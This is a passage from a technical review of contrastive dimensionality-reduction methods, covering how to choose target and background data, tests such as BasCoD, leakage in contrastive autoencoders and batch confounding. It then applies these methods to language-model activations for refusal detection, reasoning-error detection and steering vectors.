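The recordings from before and after the task differed in more than the rat's experience of the track. The rat may have been more tired afterwards, and the electrodes may have shifted slightly. The two leading components resemble activity on the track, so fatigue or electrode movement is unlikely to explain them, but the contrast between the recordings could not have ruled these out by itself. If the team had been looking for something without a known template, it could not have checked the components this way.

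Suppose the monkey presses the left button on 90 of 100 low-frequency trials and the right button on 90 of 100 high-frequency trials. The invented neuron's average firing rate is then 11 over all left-button trials and 23 over all right-button trials. The difference of 12 is three times the true effect of the decision, because most of it comes from the stimulus. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of frequency and button restores the correct value of 4. But if the monkey always pressed left after a low frequency and right after a high one, only the rates of 10 and 24 would be available, and no analysis of these trials could determine how much of the difference of 14 came from the stimulus and how much from the decision.

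Two unmatched recordings are like this last case. Unequal numbers of trials can also distort covariances, as Kobak and colleagues showed in a simulation with two variables and two measurements. The measurements were uncorrelated when every combination of the variables had 10 trials, but their correlation was 0.8 when two combinations had 100 trials and the others had 10.

For the rats, a crossed design would add a second group that rested instead of running on the track. Tiredness and electrode movement would affect both groups, while experience of the track would affect only one. Another option, which doesn't need a second group, is to return to the original condition. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, animals ran through a maze in three blocks, with the same goals in the first and third blocks and different goals in the second. The researchers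 pooled the first and third blocks and compared them with the second using demixed PCA. If the recordings drift at a steady rate and the blocks are equally long, the drift cancels out.

Crossing separates only the variables that the experimenter varies independently. In another of Kobak and colleagues' datasets, rats smelled an odour and then moved to a water port on the left or right. The components labelled "decision" may partly reflect the direction of movement or the rat's position, because each choice meant moving to a different port.

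Some combinations may also never occur. When another group of rats classified mixtures of two odours, they made so few mistakes on the pure odours that Kobak and colleagues left those odours out of the calculation. A language model that refuses nearly every harmful request creates the same gap. Without enough harmful requests that it answers, or harmless ones that it refuses, researchers cannot tell from its activations whether a direction encodes the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse.

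## Where did these methods fail in biology?

De Oliveira and colleagues could recognise the track in the rats' brain activity because they knew where the rats had run. Biologists often have nothing similar to check a component against, so a failed analysis can look like a successful one.

Better statistical methods can detect when a target has no signal of its own, reduce leakage in neural models and limit overfitting to small samples. Some methods also don't need the contrast parameter, though the researcher still has to decide what kind of difference to look for. But only a better experiment will help if the background lacks the target's nuisance variation or if batch and condition coincide.

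### Different settings, different structure

Most contrastive methods have settings that, like α, affect the result but can't be determined from the data. Hawke and colleagues reviewed the papers introducing these methods and found little guidance beyond trying a grid of values, and in some papers none. The papers typically show that a new method outperforms others at some setting, but rarely explain why that setting was chosen. If the developers used known labels to choose it, a biologist without labels should expect worse results.

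Automatic selection works only if its criterion matches the researcher's question. The manual for scPCA, a sparse contrastive PCA package in the Bioconductor software repository, describes a function that chooses α and the sparsity penalty together. It clusters the projected target data at each setting and keeps the setting with the highest average silhouette score, which favours clean clusters. In the experiment with happy and angry faces, the cleaner clusters reflected skin colour, so the function would probably have picked the wrong α. The package can also validate the choice on held-out target samples, but this probably wouldn't have helped, because held-out faces differ in skin colour too.

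Hawke and colleagues suggest looking for settings that give stable results. Stability across values of α is a poor guide because it depends on the range searched. In the earlier three-axis example, the third axis ranked highest for 25 of the 40 values, but it would never have done so if the search had stopped at α = 3. Stability across random halves of the data is more informative because it would expose a direction that came from sampling error, though not one that came from skin colour.

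Maximizing the variance ratio doesn't require choosing α. Carilli and colleagues simulated target and background datasets that share variation along two directions, with the target varying much more than the background along a third. Maximizing the ratio recovered the third direction, but contrastive PCA missed it over a wide range of α. If the shared variances were exactly equal in the two datasets, subtraction with α = 1 would leave only the third direction, so sampling error probably contributed to the failure.

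### Backgrounds that mislead

Abid and colleagues require the background to match the target's nuisance variation. The earlier two-gene example, where expression is 3b + d in gene 1 and 3b in gene 2, shows what happens when it does not. This version adds a third gene that neither batch (b) nor disease (d) affects, and gives every gene independent noise with variance 1. The correct direction is (1, 0, 0). The table shows the leading direction from contrastive PCA with α = 1 for four control groups, assuming exact covariances.

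| What varies among the controls, besides noise | Leading direction | Inside the target's subspace? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | (1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Batch, and a diet effect of 2 units on genes 1 and 3 | (0.75, 0, −0.66) | No |
| Nothing | (0.73, 0.69, 0) | Yes |
| Batch and disease, as much as among the patients | None | Yes |

In the second row, the controls eat different diets while the patients all eat hospital food. Gene 3 gets a large weight even though it varies only by noise among the patients, because subtracting it from gene 1 cancels the diet effect in the controls. In the third row, all the controls came from one batch, so contrastive PCA picks up batch variation among the patients as if it were disease. In the fourth row, undiagnosed disease among the controls cancels the signal.

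Park, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction* that researchers had no established criterion for choosing a background. They propose a test, BasCoD, that checks whether the background's subspace lies inside the target's. A dataset's subspace consists of the directions in which it varies, apart from noise. In the example, the patients' subspace is the plane of genes 1 and 2. The diet effect points partly along gene 3, so it does not lie in that plane.

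As Hawke and colleagues describe it, BasCoD uses a factor model to estimate the directions of variation in the target and in each candidate background. It then projects each background direction onto the target's subspace and computes the correlation between the direction and its projection. For a valid background, these correlations should be close to 1. The test combines them into one chi-squared statistic, and a small p-value means that the background varies in ways the target does not and should be excluded. For neural models, which have no fixed directions, BasCoD first approximates the model by a linear regression of the data on the codes.

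Park and colleagues applied the test to a range of single-cell datasets and reported that it identified backgrounds that made the target's structure clearer and easier to interpret. However, a large p-value does not show that a background is valid, because a small sample may contain too little evidence to reject an invalid one.

The last column of the table shows a more basic limitation, which is that a background with too little variation passes BasCoD's test as easily as one with the right amount. The third and fourth backgrounds are both unsuitable, but they pass because neither varies outside the target's subspace. A biologist who suspects that some nuisance variation is missing has to collect more controls or add a second background that contains it. The separate penalties of Tu and colleagues can then handle the two backgrounds together.

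### Components without a signal

Hawke, Ma and Li (2024) introduced the test mentioned earlier for whether the target has any structure of its own. Like BasCoD, it compares subspaces, but it looks for directions in the target's subspace that are missing from the background's.

The comparison uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, where the columns of U_X and U_Y are the leading eigenvectors of the two covariance matrices. If both subspaces have three dimensions and the cosines are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the first two pairs of directions nearly coincide and the third pair is 66 degrees apart.

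Sampling error alone produces some angles above zero, so the test estimates how large they would be without a target-specific signal. It draws a new target from the original target samples, with replacement, and a new background from the target and background samples combined. If the target's subspace lies inside the background's, adding target samples to the background introduces no new directions. The test repeats the resampling 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest angle exceeds the largest angle in the real data.

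The number of large angles also estimates how many components to keep, a choice most contrastive methods leave to the user. With a tolerance of 0.1, we count the cosines below 0.9, which gives one component in the example. If the target's subspace has more dimensions than the background's, we add the difference. Hawke, Ma and Li proved that this estimate converges to the true number as both samples grow, if the covariance matrices are finite and their leading eigenvalues are distinct.

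The researcher must first estimate how many dimensions each dataset has, and the estimate is sensitive to the method used. If both datasets have two dimensions but the researcher estimates three for the target, the calculation automatically reports at least one target-specific dimension. The test, however, was conservative in simulations, so it produces few false alarms but can miss real signals, especially if the data lie on a curved surface.

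The angles also don't measure how much the data vary along each direction. If patients and controls vary along the same directions, but patients vary twice as much along one of them, every angle is zero. Contrastive PCA is designed to find such differences, and Cohen's shuffling test, which uses the variance ratio, could detect this one.

The four backgrounds in the table have 1, 1, 2 and 0 target-specific dimensions. Hawke and colleagues recommend checking the background first, then testing for a signal and estimating its dimension before running a contrastive method. BasCoD's condition rules out the second background, and the dimension estimate rules out the fourth. The third passes both checks, but its estimate of 2 counts the batch effect as part of the signal, and a researcher who didn't know how the laboratory had processed the controls would have no reason to doubt it.

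### Leakage between shared and specific codes

In a contrastive autoencoder, shared variation can leak into the specific code, and target-specific variation can leak into the shared code. *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee, 2022) identified two requirements that earlier versions did not enforce. The encoder should assign a specific code of zero to every background sample, and the shared codes should follow the same distribution in both datasets. Earlier developers left out the first requirement because the usual penalty is not differentiable when every code should equal a single value.

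Weinberger and colleagues added a penalty for each requirement, based on maximum mean discrepancy. This measure uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical codes and close to 0 for distant ones. The discrepancy between two sets of codes is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. With enough samples, it is zero only if the two sets have the same distribution. One penalty compares the background's specific codes with zero, and the other compares the shared codes of the two datasets.

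They tested the new version on photographs of celebrities wearing hats or glasses, leukaemia cells from before and after a transplant, and gut cells from mice with one of two infections. The backgrounds were photographs of celebrities with neither accessory, cells from healthy people and cells from healthy mice. To measure leakage, they trained logistic-regression classifiers on the codes. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on codes from Abid and Zou's contrastive autoencoder and on codes from the new version.

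| What the classifier predicts | Faces | Leukaemia cells | Gut cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target or background, from the shared code (lower is better) | 68% → 51% | 84% → 74% | 69% → 56% |
| Background sample's specific code or zero (lower is better) | 87% → 73% | 92% → 53% | 84% → 51% |
| Group within the target, from the specific code (higher is better) | 75% → 87% | 88% → 95% | 83% → 95% |
| Group within the target, from the shared code (lower is better) | 81% → 58% | 77% → 76% | 90% → 78% |

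The penalties reduced leakage in every row, and the specific codes became better at distinguishing the groups. But the shared codes still identified the mouse's infection 78% of the time and were almost as informative about the transplant as before. Some of this information may belong in the shared code, which should reflect the transplant if it changes the proportions of cell types that healthy people also have. The accuracies also depend on group sizes, so chance accuracy is not necessarily 50%.

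Each penalty has a weight that the researcher must set, so repairing the leakage adds two tuning parameters. The benefit also depends on the task. In the CRISPR screen described earlier, where the model had to distinguish far more groups, reducing the overlap between the codes only slightly improved the match with known biology.

Penalties would be unnecessary if the data determined the correct split between the codes. Lopez and colleagues studied when this happens, calling a model identifiable if every other model that generates the same two datasets divides the variation between the codes in the same way. Their counterexample has two shared factors, z₁ and z₂, and one specific factor, s. A second model rotates the point (z₁, z₂) by the angle s before passing it to the decoder. Background samples have s = 0, so they do not rotate. Target samples do, but the shared factors have a round Gaussian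 distribution, which rotation does not change. The second model therefore mixes the specific factor into the shared code but generates the same data as the first, so more samples would not help a researcher choose between them.

Lopez and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the decoder never maps two different codes to the same output and is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of linear pieces joined without gaps. Networks with the common ReLU activation function are piecewise affine. The theorem also covers linear models. It holds for measurements with Gaussian noise and for common models of counts, but it requires further assumptions for yes-or-no measurements.

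The theorem assumes that the researcher knows how many shared and specific factors there are, which is rarely true. A model with too many factors can use the spare capacity to copy variation into the wrong code. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, existing kinds of penalties considerably reduced this problem. The proof therefore explains why contrastive autoencoders can work, but it does not guarantee that they will separate shared from specific factors in any particular dataset.

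Contrastive independent component analysis is a linear alternative that compares statistics beyond variance, such as skewness. According to *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026), the method has strong identifiability guarantees and does not assume Gaussian data.

### Few trials and loose electrodes

Common spatial patterns chooses the electrode weighting with the largest variance ratio between two conditions, so chance differences in the sample inflate the ratio it finds. Suppose 27 electrodes record 100 independent, normally distributed samples in each of two identical conditions. The true ratio is 1 for every weighting, but the largest ratio in the sample will typically be about 4.6. With 1,000 samples per condition, it falls to about 1.5. EEG readings taken milliseconds apart are highly correlated, so a long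 recording contains far fewer independent samples than readings.

A single bad trial can have the same effect. In the earlier example with two electrodes, the best weighting had a variance ratio of 4. We could add a third electrode that records only unrelated noise with a variance of 1. If it comes loose in one of the 50 left-hand trials and its variance in that trial jumps to 200, its average variance over the left-hand trials is (49 + 200)/50, or about 5, compared with 1 over the right-hand trials. Common spatial patterns would rank the loose electrode above the brain signal.

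The standard fix is to add μ to the diagonal of the background covariance, as for the variance ratio. This greatly affects directions with little background variance and hardly affects the others. With μ = 1, the loose electrode's score falls from 5 to 2.5, while the best score for the other two electrodes falls from 4 to 2.65, so the brain signal now ranks first. The new weighting, about (2.4, −1), has a true variance ratio of 3.8, slightly below the best score of 4 without the correction.

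Regularisation also helps with real recordings. Lotte and Guan (2011), in *Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs*, compared the original method with ten regularised versions on EEG from 17 people. The best versions improved median classification accuracy by nearly 10%. The two best overall penalise large weights, one by adding the same μ to every diagonal entry. Choosing μ is easier here than choosing α in genomics, because researchers know which movement the person was asked to imagine in each trial and can check accuracy on held-out trials.

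The correction does not distinguish artefacts from real signals. If the loose electrode normally had a variance of 10 and jumped to 2,000, its score with μ = 1 would be about 4.5, and it would rank first again. A researcher can guard against this by discarding trials with extreme variance or by using the median over trials, which one bad trial barely changes. Neither step helps if the artefact occurs throughout one condition, such as when a person tenses their jaw whenever they imagine moving their left hand.

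### When batch and condition coincide

If a laboratory processes all its patients' samples in one batch and all its controls in another, no algorithm can separate the disease's effect on average expression from the batch's. The same problem arose with the monkey that always pressed left after a low frequency, because the effect of the frequency could not be separated from the effect of the choice.

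Contrastive PCA avoids part of this problem because it centres the two datasets separately, which removes any constant shift between the batches but not differences in spread. If the laboratory processed the patients' samples over several weeks and the controls' in one day, week-to-week variation would occur only in the target, as with the third background in the earlier table. The same happens when a researcher takes target and background prompts from different collections and only one collection varies in format.

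Partial overlap between batch and condition is more deceptive, because correction is possible but can make the result look too certain. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2016) described this problem in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence in downstream analyses*. Researchers often subtract estimated batch effects and then analyse the corrected data as if there had never been any batches, which ignores the uncertainty in those estimates.

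For example, suppose one batch has nine patients and one control, and the other has one patient and nine controls. Only comparisons within a batch are free of the batch effect, and in each batch one of the two groups has only one person. If expression varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the corrected difference is 0.75. A simple comparison of the ten patients with the ten controls in the corrected data would give a standard error of 0.45. A test designed to flag 5% of unaffected genes would then flag about 24% of them.

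Researchers can fix this error by estimating the batch and disease effects in a single model, which gives the correct standard error of 0.75. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* suggests that analysing each batch separately is sometimes better than correcting for batch. It also argues that researchers looking for genes whose expression differs between conditions should use the original measurements instead of a compressed representation. These approaches report the uncertainty correctly, but the estimate remains imprecise.

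Some neural models are designed to recover biological states that occur in only one batch. *Multi-batch single-cell comparative atlas construction by deep learning disentanglement* describes CODAL, which models technical and biological effects separately and penalises statistical dependence between them. This can work if other cell types occur in every batch, because comparing those cells across batches shows the technical effect. If all the patients' cells are in one batch and all the controls' cells are in the other, this comparison is impossible. The model's output then depends on its assumption that technical and biological effects are independent, which can't be confirmed from the data.

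Laboratories can avoid this problem by mixing the groups before processing the samples. With five patients and five controls in each batch, the standard error in the example would be 0.45, the value that the faulty analysis reported, without any additional samples.

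## What should serve as target and background in a language model?

Language-model researchers have more control over their samples than laboratory scientists do, because they can run the same prompt through two models or rewrite one question in twenty ways. This lets them build a background that differs from the target almost only in the property of interest, although no design removes every other difference.

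### Five designs

| Target | Background | What the contrast can isolate | What it may pick up instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, mixed | Harmless prompts | Variation that harmful prompts add | Topics and wording found only in the harmful prompts |
| A trained model's activations | Its base version's activations on the same prompts | Variation that training increased | Other effects of training, such as a new chat format |
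| Prompts for one concept | Prompts for many other concepts | What is particular to that concept | Quirks in how that concept's prompts were written |
| Rewrites that change a sentence's meaning | Rewrites that keep it | Sensitivity to meaning | Changes in wording that come with the new meaning |
| Faulty reasoning steps | Correct reasoning steps | What changes when reasoning goes wrong | Position, because errors tend to come later |

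The target can be a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, with only harmless prompts as the background. Abid and colleagues recommended this pattern of comparing a mixed group with a homogeneous one. The researcher needs some prompts known to be harmless, but doesn't have to label the prompts in the mixture. No published study appears to have tried this on a language model.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers 269 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains a request that a model should refuse as unsafe, a similar one that it should decline for lack of knowledge, and a control for each. The controls are minimal edits that remove the reason for refusing but keep the topic, key terms and structure. The paper subtracts the controls' activations directly instead of using contrastive PCA. 269 sets are few for estimating the covariance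 matrices that contrastive PCA needs.

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) runs identical prompts through a trained model and its base version, so differences between prompts cannot explain an increase in variance. The comparison does not show which of the many effects of training caused the increase. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering, which compares one concept with the average of many others. Averaging dilutes a nuisance that is strong in only one of those other concepts, a problem Tu and colleagues addressed with separate penalties.

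### A background without the nuisance variation

The earlier two-axis example, with topic first and behaviour second, shows how a poor background fails. The pooled target has covariance [26, 1.5 / 1.5, 3.25], and PCA returns (1.00, 0.07), which is almost pure topic. Suppose every background prompt comes from the same cookbook, so the background has only a little noise along each axis and its covariance is diag(1, 1). Contrastive PCA with α = 1 then uses

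[26, 1.5 / 1.5, 3.25] − [1, 0 / 0, 1] = [25, 1.5 / 1.5, 2.25]

whose leading direction is again (1.00, 0.07). Changing α does not help, because this background lowers the score of every direction by the same amount. A background with the right topic variation, diag(25, 1), gives (0.55, 0.83) at α = 1.

A larger α can partly compensate for a background that has some topic variation but too little. With diag(12, 1), the cosine with the behaviour axis is 0.12 at α = 1 and 0.62 at α = 2. But a researcher without labels would not know to increase α.

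The cookbook prompts would pass BasCoD, the background-validity test from genomics, because the target varies in every way they do. Hawke and colleagues review both BasCoD and a test for target-specific dimensions, but no published study appears to have applied either to language-model activations. Researchers can still check the nuisances they know about, for example by comparing the range of topics in the two datasets.

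### Rewrites that change or keep the meaning

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for directions that respond to a sentence's meaning but not its wording. They made 1,400 groups of sentences, each built around one anchor sentence, with 20 rewrites that keep the anchor's meaning and 20 that change it. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", one rewrite that keeps the meaning is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one that changes it asks about France's currency. Half of the meaning-changing rewrites switch to a different topic.

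The method subtracts the anchor's activation from each rewrite's activation. It then averages the outer products of these differences to get one matrix for changed meanings, S_changed, and one for kept meanings, S_kept. The chosen directions maximize

vᵀS_changed v / vᵀ(S_kept + εI)v

This is the variance ratio with a small correction ε, but with distances measured from the anchor instead of the mean, so a shift shared by all the rewrites counts.

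To compare methods, Dasgupta's team took the vector between the average activations of two groups and measured the share of its squared length that lay outside the chosen directions. They call this share nuisance energy. A low value means that the directions capture most of the difference in meaning. These are the results for Llama:

| Layer | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|
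| 1 | 0.732 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.885 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.957 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.969 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

At layer 16, PCA missed 97% of the difference between the groups, contrastive PCA 1.5% and the ratio method 0.5%. This gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's set-up. The paper uses half of each group's rewrites, ten of each kind, to find the directions, and the methods normally keep 32. An anchor and 20 rewrites span at most 20 dimensions after centring. PCA with 32 components would keep all of these dimensions, including every direction that the other two methods could learn from the same sentences. It could do this much worse only if the comparison used different data or fewer components.

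Other comparisons in the paper show smaller gaps. On sentences with ambiguous rewrites, such as "I saw the man with a telescope", the nuisance energy at layer 3 was 0.117 for PCA, 0.072 for contrastive PCA and 0.023 for the ratio method. Average accuracy in identifying which model had produced a set of activations was 86.1% for PCA, 89.3% for contrastive PCA and 95.5% for the ratio method. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap at layer 16.

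Nuisance energy also measures only what the chosen directions capture, not whether they exclude differences in wording. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this separately by replacing part of an activation with the same part from another sentence. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the component along the chosen directions gave 0.040 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.360 when its meaning differed. Swapping the rest of the activation gave 0.138 for paraphrases and 0.114 for sentences with different meanings. The chosen directions were thus sensitive to meaning, but the rest of the activation held more than irrelevant wording, since swapping it changed the output even between paraphrases.

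These directions respond to any change in meaning. To find a refusal direction this way, a researcher would need target edits that make a request harmful and background edits that leave it harmless.

### Keeping the shift in the average

Ordinary contrastive PCA centres the target and background separately, so it cannot find a behaviour that changes only the average activation. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, add the difference between the averages back into the matrix:

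M = δδᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

Here δ is the average activation for faulty reasoning steps minus the average for correct ones, and C₁ and C₀ are their respective covariance matrices. Along a direction v, the average squared distance between a faulty step and a correct one is (vᵀδ)² + vᵀC₁v + vᵀC₀v, and between two correct steps it is 2vᵀC₀v. At α = 1, subtracting the second from the first gives vᵀMv, so the top eigenvector is the direction along which the average squared distance between faulty and correct steps most exceeds that between correct steps.

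In the two-axis example, the covariances are equal, so M = δδᵀ at α = 1 and the method returns the difference of means. Using a half-and-half mixture as the target also preserves δ, but gives it half as much weight relative to differences in spread. If the topic variance is 35 in the positive class and 25 in the negative, the returned direction has a cosine of 0.55 with the behaviour axis when using M and 0.33 when using the mixture.

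Xenos and colleagues preserve shifts by measuring every concept from the average of all the concept means. This works only with more than two concepts. Suppose the mean of one of K concepts differs by δ from the mean shared by the others, and all K have the same covariance. Subtracting the average background once leaves (K − 2)/K times δδᵀ. With ten concepts, 80% of δδᵀ remains, but with two, none does, because the two means are equally far from their midpoint.

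Alvarez and Baheri use M to detect reasoning errors. For each step of a solution, they average the activations over its tokens, subtract the average of the correct steps in the same solution, and rescale. They project the result onto the top 16 eigenvectors of M with α = 1. A small neural network then scores each step from its position in this space and its movement since the previous steps.

This network, the teacher, needs labels showing which steps are correct even at test time, so it cannot be used as a detector in practice. A second network, the student, learns from the labels and the teacher's scores but needs only the raw activations at test time. The table compares both networks with a linear probe on AUROC for individual steps and on how often each method located the first error.

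| Benchmark | AUROC: teacher | Student | Probe | First error found: teacher | Student | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 | 68.7% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 68.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 | 68.7% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 89.3% |

The student had a higher AUROC than the probe on every benchmark. But on ProcessBench, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token found the first error 46.3% of the time, more often than the student did.

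The teacher's results are hard to interpret because it uses the labels to centre each solution on the average of its correct steps. Suppose a solution has five correct steps and one labelled faulty, and all six come from the same distribution. The faulty step's expected squared distance from the average is 1.2 times the variance, compared with 0.8 times for each correct step, because only the correct steps contribute to the average. The teacher could use this gap even if errors left no trace in the activations. It could also use position, because the method treats every step after the first error as faulty.

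When Alvarez and Baheri trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the student's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. The teacher scored between 0.59 and 0.91, but it also received step labels for the new benchmark. Alvarez and Baheri did not compare versions of M with and without δδᵀ, so their results do not show whether keeping the shift in the average improved detection.

### More dimensions than prompts

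Even a well-chosen background can mislead if it is too small. With 1,000 background prompts, at least 3,097 of the 4,096 dimensions in a Llama-3.1-8B activation have no measured variance, and a large α favours those directions.

Suppose the target and background each contain 1,000 prompts from the same source, with normally distributed activations and a true variance of 1 in every direction. At a very large α, contrastive PCA picks the direction with the most target variance among those where the background sample has zero variance. By chance alone, the target variance in that direction will be about 7.6. On new prompts, the target and background variances there would both be about 1.

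Real activations usually vary mainly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, which makes the problem less severe. Alvarez and Baheri note that this effective dimension, not the full dimension, determines how many samples their method needs.

Shrinking the background covariance towards the identity matrix can stop the variance ratio from ranking a chance direction above a real signal. For example, a real signal might have a measured variance of 20 in the target and 1 in the background. If we add 0.0001 to each background variance, the ratio is 76,000 for the chance direction above and 20 for the signal. If we add 1, the ratios are 7.6 and 10, so the signal ranks first.

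The same correction doesn't change which directions contrastive PCA finds, because adding a constant to every background variance lowers all the scores equally. Blending in the identity matrix also scales down the original background covariance, which has the same effect as choosing a smaller α.

Another remedy is to reduce the activations to their leading components first. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), for example, applies PCA before modelling the distribution of activations. With 50 components fixed in advance and 1,000 prompts per dataset, every remaining direction would be measured, and the largest variance ratio between two datasets drawn from the same distribution would typically be just under 2. However, this step discards any signal outside those components.

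Removing only the directions with zero variance may not be enough. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite projections, so that the two projections sum to nearly zero. When they optimized only for a small sum, the search favoured low-variance directions, where the sum is small because both projections are small. Even after they removed the zero-variance directions and fixed the vector's length, average accuracy on five datasets was only 58% to 74%. The full method, which also favours large projections, reached 87% to 100%. They conclude that the sum should be small relative to the projections themselves, and so arrive at a ratio like those used in contrastive methods.

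Whatever the remedy, researchers should find the direction on one set of prompts and measure its variances on another. In the example with identical datasets, this check would show that the apparent variance of 7.6 arose by chance. What the check can detect also depends on how the held-out prompts resemble the original ones. Dasgupta and colleagues held out half of each group's rewrites, which tests new wordings of the same anchor but not new subjects. A random split would also have missed the student's near-chance results on new benchmarks.

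### Token position and prompt length

In *Skin-Deep*, the largest gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was 7.3 standard deviations at the last token, 2.9 when averaged over all tokens, and 0.2 at the first token.

The last token is not always better than averaging over tokens. Dasgupta and colleagues preferred the last token because it gave lower nuisance energy in all four models they compared. But averaging did better in their swap experiments on three of those models, where it gave a larger ratio of the effect of changing the meaning to the effect of paraphrasing.

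For steering, the best tokens to use depend on whether the text stops at the prompt or includes an answer. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different texts and token positions, using standard methods such as averages and PCA. When the text was only a prompt requesting a behaviour, using the last token gave an average success rate of 48%, compared with 33% for averaging over the prompt. When the text also included an answer showing the behaviour, the last token gave 25% and averaging gave 43%. Ye and colleagues argue that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour.

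The target and background should also match in length. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee and colleagues matched 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts by token count. A mismatch affects the variance of activations averaged over tokens, even if every prompt within a dataset has the same length. If tokens varied independently, averaging over 20 of them would leave four times as much variance as averaging over 80. Shorter target prompts would then show extra variance in every direction, and centring would not remove it. Real tokens are correlated, so the effect would usually be smaller.

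Matching only the average length is not enough. If target prompts range from 10 to 200 tokens while every background prompt has about 100, length varies much more in the target, and contrastive PCA may return length as the signal.

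## Does removing background variation give better steering directions?

Contrastive dimensionality reduction requires background data, which take effort to collect, whereas the difference of means requires only two averages. A theoretical argument and several experiments also support using the difference of means for steering.

### The case for the difference of means

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked which single vector v best turns activations without a behaviour into activations with it. They paired a question and an answer that shows the behaviour with the same question and an answer that does not. The error to minimize is the average over pairs of

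‖a⁺ − (a⁻ + v)‖²

The best v is the mean of the paired differences, because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to them. But the theorem is about activations rather than behaviour, so the best v still includes any difference in topic between the two sets.

Im and Li compared four kinds of steering vector in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, on seven behaviours that included refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and wealth seeking. On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means was the most accurate for all seven behaviours. Its accuracy averaged 75%, against 57% for a classifier's weights and 53% for PCA on paired differences. For refusal, the three methods scored 90%, 80% and 64%, in the same order.

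The comparison put both PCA and the classifier at a disadvantage. Im and Li note that their version of PCA has no solution when every pair differs by the same vector, so it apparently subtracts the mean difference first, as ordinary PCA software does. The classifier's vector was much shorter than the difference of means, and they tried multipliers only up to 3, so its worse results may be partly due to its length rather than its direction.

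The results for free-form answers were closer. GPT-4 graded how well each answer matched the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the grades after adding and after subtracting each vector. The difference of means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector changed the grade by 7.58 points and the difference of means changed it by 2.28.

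A single offset can also overshoot. On questions where the model already preferred the desired answer, steering with the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 34 percentage points for refusal. Across the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering worked better when the two classes were well separated along the difference of means. When activations within a class vary widely, no single offset suits most of them.

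Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *AxBench*, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model gave each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one poor grade lowers it sharply. The difference of means averaged 0.239, PCA 0.105 and a linear probe 0.098. The probe steered worse than the difference of means but detected concepts about as well, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.942, as one would expect if probes are filters rather than patterns. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

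The AxBench training data contain nuisance variation that a better method could remove. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples in response to instructions from the genre that suited the concept (text, code or mathematics). The model to be steered wrote the negative examples in response to instructions from all three genres. The difference of means therefore includes differences in author and genre.

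### Subtracting an average background

The simplest correction is to subtract a background average. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* to steer towards behaviours with no obvious opposite, such as writing fantasy stories. They subtracted the average activation over a sample of general training text from the average over fantasy stories. The fantasy average alone is a poor steering vector because activations on all kinds of text share a large offset from zero.

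In GPT-2 XL without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all best matched the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and the sport vector matched "victorious". Another test gave GPT-J six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%, but it did not help at every layer.

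Mean-centring removes only what the target examples share with general text. If all the fantasy stories used a first-person narrator, the vector would still push the model towards first-person narration.

Ye and colleagues used a more closely matched background. Their target prompts contain an instruction or demonstrations, followed by a question and the opening words of an answer. In a prompt for steering towards dogs, for example, the earlier text mentions dogs and the last line is "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The background prompt is the same question and opening without the earlier text. Subtracting its last-token activation from the target prompt's removes the effect of the wording the two prompts share and leaves the effect of the earlier text.

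The table shows how often steering produced a readable response with the desired behaviour. Each vector is an average. The rates cover four kinds of task, including refusal.

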